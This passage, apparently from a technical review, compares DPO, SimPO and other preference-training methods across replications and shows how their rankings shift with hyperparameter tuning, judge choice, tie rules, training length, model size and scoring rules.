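The new judge may not be the only cause of the changes. Before preference training, the Llama-3-Base model had a raw win rate of 4.6% in the original study and 10.2% in the new one, while SimPO's fell by six points. Differences in the models' answers or in how the two teams ran the models could have contributed. Pang and colleagues were also proposing their own method, which came first on AlpacaEval.

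### Retraining with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, retrained eight methods, trying at least six values of the main setting and four learning rates for each. They started from Llama 3.1 8B and used the same training data as Meng and colleagues' Base models. These are the results for the four best methods:

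| Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| IPO | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |

SimPO still beat DPO on all three measures, but its length-controlled lead was only 0.8 points, less than one standard error. In the original study, that lead was 3.8 points on Llama-3-Base. With a smaller Llama model, DPO led SimPO by 0.9 points after length control and by 0.4 on Arena-Hard. ORPO moved from the lower half of Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Base ranking to the top of Gorbatovski and colleagues' ranking, but the latter had changed the method, giving it a separate first stage of training and an extra setting to tune.

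The other four methods scored below all four in the table on both measures, with 20.8% to 23.2% after length control and 13.5% to 17.3% on Arena-Hard. These lower-scoring methods train on the preferred and rejected answers separately, whereas the top four compare the two directly. Changing the benchmark reordered the top four but did not move any method from one group to the other.

In a test on summarising Reddit posts, which of DPO and SimPO ranked higher depended on how ties were counted. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each method with reference summaries. DPO had 456 wins, 5 ties and 39 losses, and SimPO had 458 wins, 1 tie and 41 losses. If only wins count, SimPO leads by 91.6% to 91.2%. If a tie counts as half a win, both score exactly 91.7%. If ties are dropped, DPO leads by 92.1% to 91.8%. The two methods are effectively equal on this task, but a table could rank either one first,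 depending on the tie rule it used.

### Other tasks and settings

In several other comparisons, DPO matches or slightly outperforms SimPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports MT-Bench scores, averaged over four models, of 9.05 for DPO, 9.00 for R-DPO and 8.98 for SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO scored about one point lower than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers.

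Training length can change a method's win rate by more than these gaps. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compared models with an instruction-tuned baseline on AlpacaEval's prompts, using GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges. In one setup, DPO's win rate fell from 71.8% to 53.2% by the fifth pass through the training data. In another, SimPO's fell from about 37% to between 5% and 20%. A ranking of the two methods could therefore depend on when the researcher stopped training.

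The order of methods can change with model size even without a judge. Li scored answers to school maths problems by whether the final number was correct. Among 20 methods tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, none was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. With 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors on 1,319 problems. Li appears to have used 0.1 for one of SimPO's main settings, where Meng and colleagues used 2.0 to 2.5, so the result on the smaller model may understate how well SimPO can perform.

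The scoring rule also affected this comparison. In Li's main results, an answer counts only if it is in the required format. With a looser rule for finding the final number, the larger SimPO model scored 4.9 points lower and a model trained only on correct solutions scored 3.9 points higher, which cut SimPO's lead over that model from 9.4 points to 0.6.
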